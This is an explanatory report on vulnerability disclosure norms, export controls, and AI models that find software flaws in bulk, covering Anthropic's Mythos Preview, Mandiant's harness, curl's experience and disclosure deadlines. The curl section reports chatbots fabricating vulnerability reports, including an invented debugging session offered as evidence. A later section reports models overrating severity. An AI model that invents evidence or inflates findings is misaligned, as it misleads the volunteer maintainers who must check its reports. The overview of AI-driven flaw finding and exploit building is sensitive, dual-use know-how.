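# Disclosure Rules and Export Controls for AI That Finds Software Vulnerabilities

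## What vulnerability disclosure and export controls are

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of sharing information about a software security flaw, first with the people who can repair it and later with everyone who uses the software. Export control is the branch of trade law under which a government requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign recipients. Disclosure practices developed among programmers and security researchers, separately from export controls, which came from defence and trade officials. Both are now relevant to AI systems that find security flaws, because restricting what people reveal about the flaws and restricting who gets the AI are both ways to keep the flaws from attackers.

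A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, don't give anyone that power. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, says in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the term is hard to define. It instead gives a range of consequences, from learning a stranger's email address to taking over a computer to causing bodily injury. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Researchers often write a small exploit, called a "proof of concept", to show that a flaw is real. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the software. At a large company, maintainers are usually paid engineers, but the open-source components in much commercial software may be maintained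 by one or two volunteers.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose that in 2019 a volunteer who maintains a free library for opening compressed files adds support for a new format. (A library is code that other programmers build into their own products.) The new code reads the data's stated length from the file, then copies that much data into memory without checking that it fits. Ordinary files cause no trouble, but a file with a false length makes the program write over neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can shape such a file so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

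From that day, anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it. Nobody has found it yet, including the maintainer, which is why *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020) rates the threat as quite low when a flaw is first introduced. Meanwhile, a few thousand products adopt the library.

In February 2026 a security researcher feeds the library malformed files until it crashes, and works out why. If a criminal gang or an intelligence service found the flaw before her, it has a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet, and can attack any product that contains the library. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier search by Bilge and Dumitraş through data from 11 million computers, which found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average.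 The search could count only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so the true number was presumably higher.

The researcher writes privately to the maintainer. This starts an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maintainer prepares a patch. The maintainer first triages the report, which means reproducing the crash, confirming that the report describes a real vulnerability, and rating its severity. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical. This one scores 7.8, which is high. It falls short of critical mainly because the victim has to open a file.

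Secrecy during the embargo doesn't protect users from an attacker who finds the flaw independently or learns of it through a leak. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, warns about both risks. A leak becomes more likely as more parties share the embargo, and our maintainer may need to bring in several companies that ship the library inside their own products.

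On 10 March the maintainer releases a corrected version and an advisory describing the problem. The flaw also gets a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a unique identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers and write the records, each within its own scope. By November 2026 the catalogue held about 418,000 records.

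Software maintainers normally release a patch before a vulnerability is published, or on the same day. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed the sequence for 312 vulnerabilities. The fix came before disclosure in 268 of them and after it in 19, and seven had no fix. Even when a fix comes first, it may not reach every download site before the announcement. When the Apache project repaired its James mail server in October 2017, a fixed component went up on one download site on the 19th, the announcement followed late that evening, and the release appeared on GitHub the next morning. A flaw can also become public with no fix. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, gave maintainers 45 days and would then publish anyway, sometimes with a proof of concept. The 2020 npm study rated the threat at that stage as high.

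When a vulnerability is published, defenders learn what to install, but attackers also learn where to look. An attacker who could never have found the missing length check unaided can find it by comparing the old and new versions of the library. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks on their 18 vulnerabilities grew by a factor of up to 100,000 once the flaws were public. Charrier and Weiner later studied 138 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited before or after disclosure, and put the average time to exploit at five days.

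So the danger continues after the patch is released, because every product that contains the library has to adopt the new version, and then every user has to install the updated product. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes how the speed of these updates varies. Cloud providers and app stores can update most customers quickly, but traditional software is updated only when someone takes action. An internet-connected device may need new firmware or physical replacement, and may never be fixed. A phone app that uses our invented library is safe within a week or two, while a hospital scanner containing the 2019 code may still be open to attack in 2028.

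Public records are a poor guide to how often attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered the 3,758 vulnerabilities in one large database that had evidence of exploitation, and found a dated patch for only 15.7%. After they removed cases with unusable dates, 366 remained in which they could tell which date came first. Patch evidence came first in 307 of these and exploitation evidence in 59, where the patch followed by a median of 7.6 days. The count of 59 probably understates the problem, because most of the exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks began earlier. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found no date for when anyone told the vendor about any of the 3,758 flaws. Disclosure rules try to govern the private period between report and patch, and for these flaws that period left no dates an outsider could check.

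### Full disclosure, non-disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Our researcher could instead have published everything at once in February. Under full disclosure, the finder releases all the details, usually with a proof of concept, and gives the vendor little or no warning. The case for it, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, is that users learn the full extent of the danger, can defend themselves, and can demand action from a vendor who would otherwise delay. It makes most sense if one assumes that attackers already know about the flaw or soon will, because then secrecy only keeps the information from the victims. If that assumption is wrong, the finder has shown attackers a flaw they didn't know about before a patch exists.

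She could also have told nobody, or sold her silence to the vendor under a non-disclosure agreement. Staying silent rests on the opposite assumption, that attackers won't find the flaw by themselves. Hardly anyone can test this assumption. CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes are scarce because the flaws stay hidden. A milder variant, in which the vendor quietly warns its own customers, works for a product with forty known buyers but not for a free library whose maintainer doesn't know who uses it.

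She followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, agrees on a date with the vendor, and publishes after a patch or a deadline. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes this as the de facto practice today. It assumes that attackers are unlikely to find this particular flaw in the next few weeks or months but may well find it eventually. That makes the deadline important, because without one a vendor can stall until coordinated disclosure becomes non-disclosure. If the vendor lets the date pass, the finder can still turn to full disclosure, and *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes finders who do. Common deadlines fall between 45 and 120 days.

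Coordinated vulnerability disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure", and some people still use that name. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that CERT/CC dropped the term because vendors and finders disagreed about what was irresponsible. Vendors objected to publishing without a patch, and finders objected to slow patching. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is empirical and depends on the chance of rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw while the first is keeping it quiet. A low chance favours long embargoes, and a high one favours short embargoes or none. Because of rediscovery, CISA and its partners tell vendors that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk.

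Two international standards describe how a vendor should handle vulnerability reports. The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), confirmed in 2024, covers how to receive reports and publish information about the remedy. The current edition of ISO/IEC 30111 (IEC, 2019) covers how to investigate a report and repair the product. Both standards are voluntary, and ISO/IEC 29147 is written for vendors who choose to practise disclosure, but a government can write similar duties into law, as the European Union has done. Both are due for change, and ISO's working draft to replace ISO/IEC 30111 addresses anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities, while the current edition addresses only vendors.

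### How export control works

US export controls start from the Commerce Control List, which is kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Each entry has a number and a technical description. Many entries are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a sensor might work equally well in a factory robot and in a missile. Before selling one abroad, a US firm has to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (BIS, 2020).

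The firm looks up the sensor's number, then checks a chart that shows which countries need a licence for items of that kind. Next it checks the buyer against the government's lists of barred and restricted parties, and it considers the end use, since some uses need a licence whatever the item. If any of these checks shows that a licence is needed, the firm applies to BIS, unless the sale fits a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet stated conditions. According to BIS's *Part 730*, only a relatively small percentage of exports under its rules require an application. The exporter does these checks itself, so the system depends heavily on firms classifying their products honestly and on penalties for those that don't.

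Sending a controlled file to a server abroad is an export, and a conversation inside the country can be one too, under the rule on deemed exports. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the Ohio firm hires an engineer from abroad on a work visa and shows her the sensor's controlled design documents, it may need the same licence as if it had sent them to her home country. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

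The deemed export rule has large exemptions. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it does not cover permanent residents, certain protected individuals such as some refugees, fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, or research that uses publicly available information. These exemptions matter a great deal to security researchers, who routinely share technical details with colleagues in other countries, often before publication.

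A control in one country achieves little if buyers can get the same item from another, so governments draw up control lists together. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among some 42 states on which arms and dual-use items to control. Its lists have no legal force of their own, so each state has to write the agreed entries into its national rules. Each state's officials decide which destinations need a licence, what exceptions apply and how strictly to judge applications. The United States puts the entries into its Commerce Control List, and BIS explains that much of that list's detail comes from lists that several governments adopted together. A short Wassenaar entry can therefore become quite different law in different countries, as happened after members agreed in 2013 to control "intrusion software".

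### Why AI raises the question now

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said it would not release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of zero-days, which Anthropic defines as flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. For many flaws still awaiting a patch,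 Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without giving the details away. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'* reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential bugs as of launch day. In an article that Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) brought to a wider readership, Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that AI is upsetting the balance between finding flaws and repairing them.

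Anthropic was using two kinds of control at once. The first is control over information about flaws, including who learns of a vulnerability, how much they learn, and when. Embargoes, deadlines and duties to report to a government control this information one flaw at a time, and they become less useful as more people become able to find the same flaw. The second is control over the tools that find flaws, through a company's choice of customers or an export licence. It can take effect before anyone has found a flaw, but it also keeps the tool from defenders who are not approved to use it. It may not last, since Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

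## How AI systems find flaws in bulk and how the findings are checked

Programmers had automatic tools for finding vulnerabilities long before language models. Static analysis reads source code without running it and flags patterns that often cause bugs. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes, which is roughly how the researcher in the invented example found the missing length check. *OpenAnt* (2026), which presents an open-source AI scanner, notes that static analysis produces many false positives, or alarms about code that is fine, while fuzzing needs a lot of infrastructure and often catches only narrow classes of bug.

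A language model reads code more like a human reviewer does. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the file-transfer tool curl and still leads its development, points out in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that a model can notice when code doesn't do what its comment describes. It can also examine code for platforms on which the maintainers can't run their other tools. This has made it very easy to produce suspected flaws, and people now spend most of their effort deciding which are real and which of the real ones matter.

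### From a suspicion to a report

Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) gives an unusually full description of the system used by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. The system is a harness, meaning ordinary software that runs AI agents in a fixed order and passes results from one to the next. One group of agents first works out what the program under review is for, which parts outsiders can reach and who should be allowed to do what. A consultant approves this description, called a threat model, before anything else runs. Other agents then list the places where outside data enters the program and collect the related code, which may be several files away.

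Agents propose vulnerabilities only at this point. They check their ideas very little, because the aim is to think of as many as possible, but the consultant sets a confidence threshold to keep the number manageable. Several new agents, run on settings that make their answers vary, then assess each hypothesis, and another agent weighs their verdicts. It can confirm the hypothesis, treat it as disproven, or reject it as outside the threat model. The harness merges duplicates and rates the remaining hypotheses by risk. A consultant then tries to reproduce each one and discards any they can't reproduce.

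Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a similar sequence in which some agents try to disprove each finding and a fresh agent then checks those that remain against the source code. This should catch careless reasoning. But agents that misunderstand the software in the same way can agree on a wrong answer, and Mandiant tells anyone building such a system to have people check the results.

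The best protection against a shared mistake is to run a script that triggers the reported flaw. Without one, the person checking has to work out from the code whether the dangerous state can ever arise, and rule out every safeguard that might prevent it. The script will later show whether the patch worked, and it can stay in the project's tests in case the flaw comes back. Stenberg asks for a script with every report because the maintainers need one anyway and will have to write it themselves if the reporter doesn't. Writing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job, but he says it now takes a prompt or two.

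Proof of a flaw works best when the program visibly breaks. But if the flaw is that any employee can open a company's payroll page, nothing crashes, and a script that opens the page proves the flaw only if someone knows who is supposed to see it. For flaws of this kind, the checker depends on the threat model, and an error in that model will carry through every later stage.

Duplicates are also hard to remove, because a single missing check can make a program crash in dozens of ways, and each crash may look like a new flaw. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals because it found that many of the flaws it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

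### Firefox and Mandiant's harness

In early 2026 Anthropic tried an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the Firefox browser. The model could already reproduce many of Firefox's old vulnerabilities, but those might have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find new ones in the current code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. One researcher checked the flaw, then two more did, and they filed it with a proposed patch. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

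Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic to stop validating each crash and send everything in bulk. Over two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. They included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

About one report in five described a vulnerability. Mozilla could accept that ratio because many of the other reports led to useful fixes and it has engineers to read them. Its engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches made them trust the reports. The other 90 reports might have been a heavy burden for a project with two volunteers.

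According to Anthropic, Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview turned up 271 vulnerabilities, which it repaired in Firefox 150. Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth of that number for Firefox 148. The increase is a poor measure of how much better the new model is, because Anthropic's comparison leaves out how much time and computing went into each search, and Mozilla by then had some practice at using AI to find flaws.

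Mandiant's best-known result comes from an investigation into stolen company code, in which its harness found over 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days. Mandiant counts all of them as true positives. Speed mattered because whoever had stolen the code could search it with AI too. Over ten months, Mandiant has also run the harness on tens of millions of lines of code and collected tens of thousands of findings. In public software, this work had led to 12 CVE records by August 2026, with about a dozen more flaws still in private disclosure. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy, concluded that the organisations receiving such reports now need to match this capacity with standard formats for evidence, automatic grouping of duplicates, and enough staff to stop checked reports from piling up.

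Outsiders cannot easily judge Mandiant's accuracy. For the two-day case, it published the number of flaws that survived review but not the number of findings its consultants rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate the true positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that prove real. The code belongs to a client and will presumably stay private. Mandiant also tests the harness on artificial programs in which its consultants have planted flaws, a sensible way to learn what the agents miss, but it described these tests without giving scores.

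### What the 94.2% rate covers

Anthropic publishes a true positive rate for its scans of open-source software. The table gives the running totals Anthropic (2026) posted on 2 November 2026 for findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models over the previous twelve months.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
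| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |

Anthropic engaged six security firms to triage the findings and write the reports for maintainers. A rate of 94.2% is very good for a scanner, but it covers only about a sixth of the candidates.

That sixth isn't a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. The true positive rate among the other 31,590 candidates seems more likely to be lower than higher, since reviewers are more likely to judge a minor flaw harmless. The rate for the whole list would be about 57% if half of the unreviewed candidates are valid, and about 91% if nine in ten are. Anthropic could narrow this range by giving the firms just 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, which would be enough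 to estimate their true positive rate to within about five percentage points.

"Valid" findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable. Anthropic counts these because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns what the maintainers think only later. It acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and calls the valid count just one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches, which stood at 629, more reliable.

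Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck was more sceptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he questioned the rate, then 91.4%, because Anthropic's public ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new one, and a low count of fixes may only mean that maintainers are slow or busy. The results when maintainers judge the findings themselves are a better reason for doubt.

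### curl's experience

curl moves data between computers and runs in phones, cars, televisions and much else, perhaps thirty billion installations in all. A handful of people maintain it. In April 2019 they started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report real vulnerabilities. By the time it ended it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, according to Stenberg.

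The bounty scheme depended on it taking effort to find a flaw or pretend to have found one. Once a chatbot could write a plausible report in seconds, people began sending in fabrications. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one of them. The faulty function it described didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the AI had invented the debugging session offered as evidence. A proof is therefore useful only if the recipient can run it, and a printout of a crash is no better than a claim. Curl's maintainers had to say "this isn't real" many times a day. They ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved their reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) admitted in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub was a mistake, and on 1 March they went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

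In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that fabrication was no longer a problem and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Stenberg also found that the share the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, about the level before AI, and that more of the remaining reports pointed to real bugs. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were after easy money, but it doesn't explain why the others started sending better reports. Better models seem the likelier cause of that.

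Good reports turned out to be more tiring than bad ones. The curl team could dismiss a fabricated report once someone recognized it, but for a real vulnerability they have to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out which old version introduced the flaw, draft a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. Assessing each issue takes hours or days, while fixing it is usually quick. By late May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg expected to publish thirty CVE records before the year was half over, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for July, which he thinks was possibly their best decision in a long while.

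A scan in May shows how maintainers' verdicts can differ from the firms'. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and one was an ordinary bug.

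The one-in-five and 94.2% figures conflict less than they appear to. The report described about twenty bugs, most of which it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. The model rarely reported a defect that didn't exist. Its mistakes were mostly about whether the behaviour it had found was a security risk. Reports from other people showed the same pattern. In *Daniel's week* (11 April 2026), Stenberg counted seven in a week, of which the team confirmed one, and wrote that such reports tended to describe "just bugs" or unclear documentation. Some of the four findings that the team rejected in May might well have passed a firm's review, and curl is an extreme case, because its maintainers had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs that other AI tools found and the remaining ones were likely to be marginal. We can't infer the rate across 680 projects from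 one, but curl's result is a reason to expect fewer vulnerabilities than the valid count suggests, at least in software that people have already searched hard.

### Why severity needs knowledge of use

A script can show that a program misbehaves, but whether this is dangerous depends on how people use the program. curl's maintainers have trouble judging the danger because they don't know how companies have set up curl in their products. Stenberg and his colleagues therefore grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical from curl's point of view alone, and leave CVSS scores to others. He finds AI bad at telling ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, and says human reporters are bad at it too.

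A dispute that ended in June 2026 shows how fine the distinction between a bug and a vulnerability can be. curl had a bug in the way it compared a website's name with the name on the site's security certificate. It mattered only for addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, so the user's computer would need a special setting to reach one. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but decided that it was too improbable to deserve a CVE record. Everyone agreed that the code had been wrong, so no test of it could have settled the dispute. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes for the CVE Program, and after more than four months MITRE agreed with curl.

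Stenberg was reluctant to issue the record because security teams all over the world have to check whether each one affects them and install updates. He complains that models now try combinations of curl's options that no real user is likely to choose, and then report whatever goes wrong.

The models also appear to overrate severity in other projects. By May 2026 reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, according to Anthropic. Garrity later compared findings that had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. His comparison covers only flaws that maintainers had already rated, which may not be typical. Still, both sets of figures point to overrating, which matters because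 people use severity to decide which findings to look at first, and an inflated rating puts an ordinary bug ahead of more urgent ones.

Ratings can also be too low. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity flaws into one serious attack, a risk that scoring each flaw separately does not account for.

A serious finding can be handled quickly when it comes with good evidence. On 15 September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanner for open-source code, sent curl a report on a memory flaw with a complete test environment that reproduced it. This allowed the curl team to confirm the flaw within hours, and they shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. Rating its severity still required people who knew how curl behaves on different systems. They rated it high rather than critical because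 a successful attack needed an unlikely set of conditions, and an attempt would most probably just crash the program.

This human judgement costs far more than the search. In an example from the company Contrast Security, quoted in Stenberg's slides, an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. Reviews at curl usually take longer than that. At four hours each, reviewing Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would occupy 70 people full-time for a year.

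### Better models or more spending

It isn't clear how much of the 2026 surge comes from better models and how much from people running them on more code with bigger budgets. The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which treats finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it as separate skills.

There is clear evidence of faster progress in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This fits what happened with Firefox, where the researchers had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found. It succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts,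 which cost about $4,000, and the test system had some of the browser's protections removed. Ben Asher and colleagues warned in March that such a wide gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later.

Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark hard enough to distinguish the best models, so it counted high and critical CVE records from 21 large organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

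Epoch AI's review also relied on curl, where Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability. The review inferred that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. The next curl release makes this doubtful. It fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, that a community effort had found after the Mythos scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One of them was 25 years old. A single scan by Mythos Preview had therefore missed most of what was left to find in curl. That supports Epoch AI's broader suspicion that effort matters a lot, but it removes the best evidence that the older tools had been thorough.

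Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Garrity's figures are compatible with better judgement of severity, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still overrate flaws. Epoch AI attributes the drop in false positives partly to the model's skill at exploits, because a model that can make an attack work has checked its own finding before any person sees it. A regulation that let defenders use a model to search for flaws but not to write exploits would therefore probably send them more false alarms, when they already have too few people to check the reports they get.

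## Disclosure deadlines and the rules AI companies have set themselves

Once a finding passes these checks, someone sends it to the maintainer under embargo and usually sets a date for publishing it, whether or not a patch is ready.

### What a deadline is for

A vendor that fixes a flaw has to pay engineers to write and test the patch, and may have to delay other work. If the vendor does nothing, most of the harm falls on customers, who can't complain about a flaw they don't know exists. So a vendor with no deadline has good reasons to put off dealing with the report. The finder can threaten to publish, but then every report may lead to a dispute. A standing deadline that is the same for everyone avoids most of this, provided vendors believe the finder will publish.

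A deadline can also be too short. If the finder publishes on day 30 and the patch arrives on day 50, attackers can read about the flaw for twenty days before users can install a fix. Until then, users can at most switch off the affected feature, if the published details identify it.

The right length for a disclosure deadline depends partly on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own. If that chance is 1% a month, three months of secrecy carries a risk of about 3%. At 20% a month, the risk is about 49% over three months and 20% over one. But a shorter deadline only reduces the risk if it gets the patch out sooner. If the maintainer needs 50 days regardless, a 30-day deadline makes the flaw public 20 days before the patch is ready. Arguments about deadlines are therefore largely about how much faster vendors could work if they had to. There is little evidence on this, since nobody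 has randomly assigned different deadlines to comparable vendors.

### How 90 days became the usual figure

No law or standard set the 90-day deadline. Since 2000, CERT/CC's default has been to publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in any company's software and gave every vendor 90 days before publishing. Stahie (2021), in *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy*, describes 90 days as widely adopted across the industry, mainly because of Google's example.

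Google has kept its 90-day deadline but changed when it publishes the details of a flaw. At first Project Zero published a report as soon as the patch was broadly available, before most users had updated. In a 2020 trial the team waited the full 90 days, however early the patch came. Since 2021 it has used what Willis (2021) calls the "90+30" model. If a vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

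By the end of July 2019, Project Zero had published 1,585 reports on fixed flaws and 66 on unfixed ones. TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* slightly overstates how well vendors did, because its figure includes fixes made after day 90. Of all 1,651 flaws, vendors fixed 1,411 (85%) within 90 days and another 174 in a 14-day grace period. Publishing the 66 unfixed flaws was presumably one reason vendors took the deadline seriously.

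Under today's rules, if a vendor ships a patch on day 20, Google publishes the details on day 50, which leaves 30 days for installing the patch. A vendor about to miss the 90-day deadline can have 14 days' grace, but only if it commits to shipping the fix within that time (Project Zero, 2019). The grace period uses up part of the 30 days, so a fix on day 100 leads to publication on day 120. If there is no patch and no commitment, the details come out on day 90. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days and at most three days' grace, and Project Zero publishes on day 37 if the patch arrives during the grace period. The vendor and Project Zero can always agree on an earlier date.

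Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, giving the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. Willis (2025) explains that the notice is meant for companies further down the supply chain. When the maker of a chip driver or video decoder has a fix, phone makers that use the component may take months to adopt it, and their customers remain exposed until they do. With the notice, the phone makers at least know that a fix is on its way. Google is applying the same trial rules to Big Sleep, the AI bug-finding project that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind.

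Willis expected the notices to be of little help to attackers because they contain no technical details. That was reasonable in 2025, but it is a weaker argument now that a scan of a large code base costs a few hundred dollars, because an attacker with a good model can use the name of a small library to decide what to scan.

The notices also show how long vendors take to fix flaws. As of 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 fix times for flaws reported that year, with a median of 42 days. Vendors finished 54 of the 57 fixes within 90 days, but only 19 within 30. The volunteers behind FreeType, a font library, took between zero and four days. Samsung's phone division usually took more than two months. Both Samsung and Apple tended to release several fixes on one day, so some of these patches may have been ready for weeks before users got them. Six more flaws had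 passed the deadline with no fix, five of them in Google's own Pixel phones and Android.

### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Anthropic started with Google's 90-day deadline and is about to abandon it. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, Anthropic argues that the old norms assumed that fixes move at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw. The company believes neither assumption still holds. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is a better response than 60 would have been.

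Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software where it has permission to look. The company aims to publish flaws of high or critical severity 30 days after reporting them, and all others after 45 days. These deadlines apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is sent a report on 31 December 2026 has until 31 March, while one who is sent a report the next day has until 31 January if the flaw is of high or critical severity.

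The old 90-day deadline did not depend on severity, but maintainers now get 15 more days to fix less severe flaws than more severe ones. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a rating, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's. This could matter because Claude rates far more flaws high or critical than maintainers do. It also gives a busy maintainer a reason to rate a serious flaw medium to get more time.

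If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Anthropic allows seven days for a patch or workaround, regardless of how the maintainer rates the flaw. It may add seven more days if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time. In other cases, it may grant one 14-day extension on request to a maintainer who is engaged and making progress.

If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC, that may have better contacts. Anthropic will still publish when the time runs out. Under the old rules it waited 30 days before bringing in a coordinator. For a serious flaw, the coordinator used to have 60 days to find someone who could fix it, and will now have 15. The shorter period affects abandoned or neglected projects, where nobody may be ready to write a patch.

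Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days (formerly 45) before publishing full technical details. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help people stop an attack, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install. The policy also commits Anthropic to publish "details" at the deadline or after the patch, whichever comes first. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, thought the same two clauses in the old version contradicted each other. The clauses are consistent if "details" means a short notice that the flaw exists and "full technical details" means enough information to exploit it. Anthropic probably intends this, but it hasn't defined either term, and a maintainer planning a release needs to know which will be published when.

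Before sending a large batch of reports to one project, Anthropic contacts the maintainers and tries to agree on a pace they can manage. This does not apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The company labels reports that originated with an AI and attaches a candidate patch where it has one. When the same mistake turns up in many projects, it aims to warn all of them before any publication.

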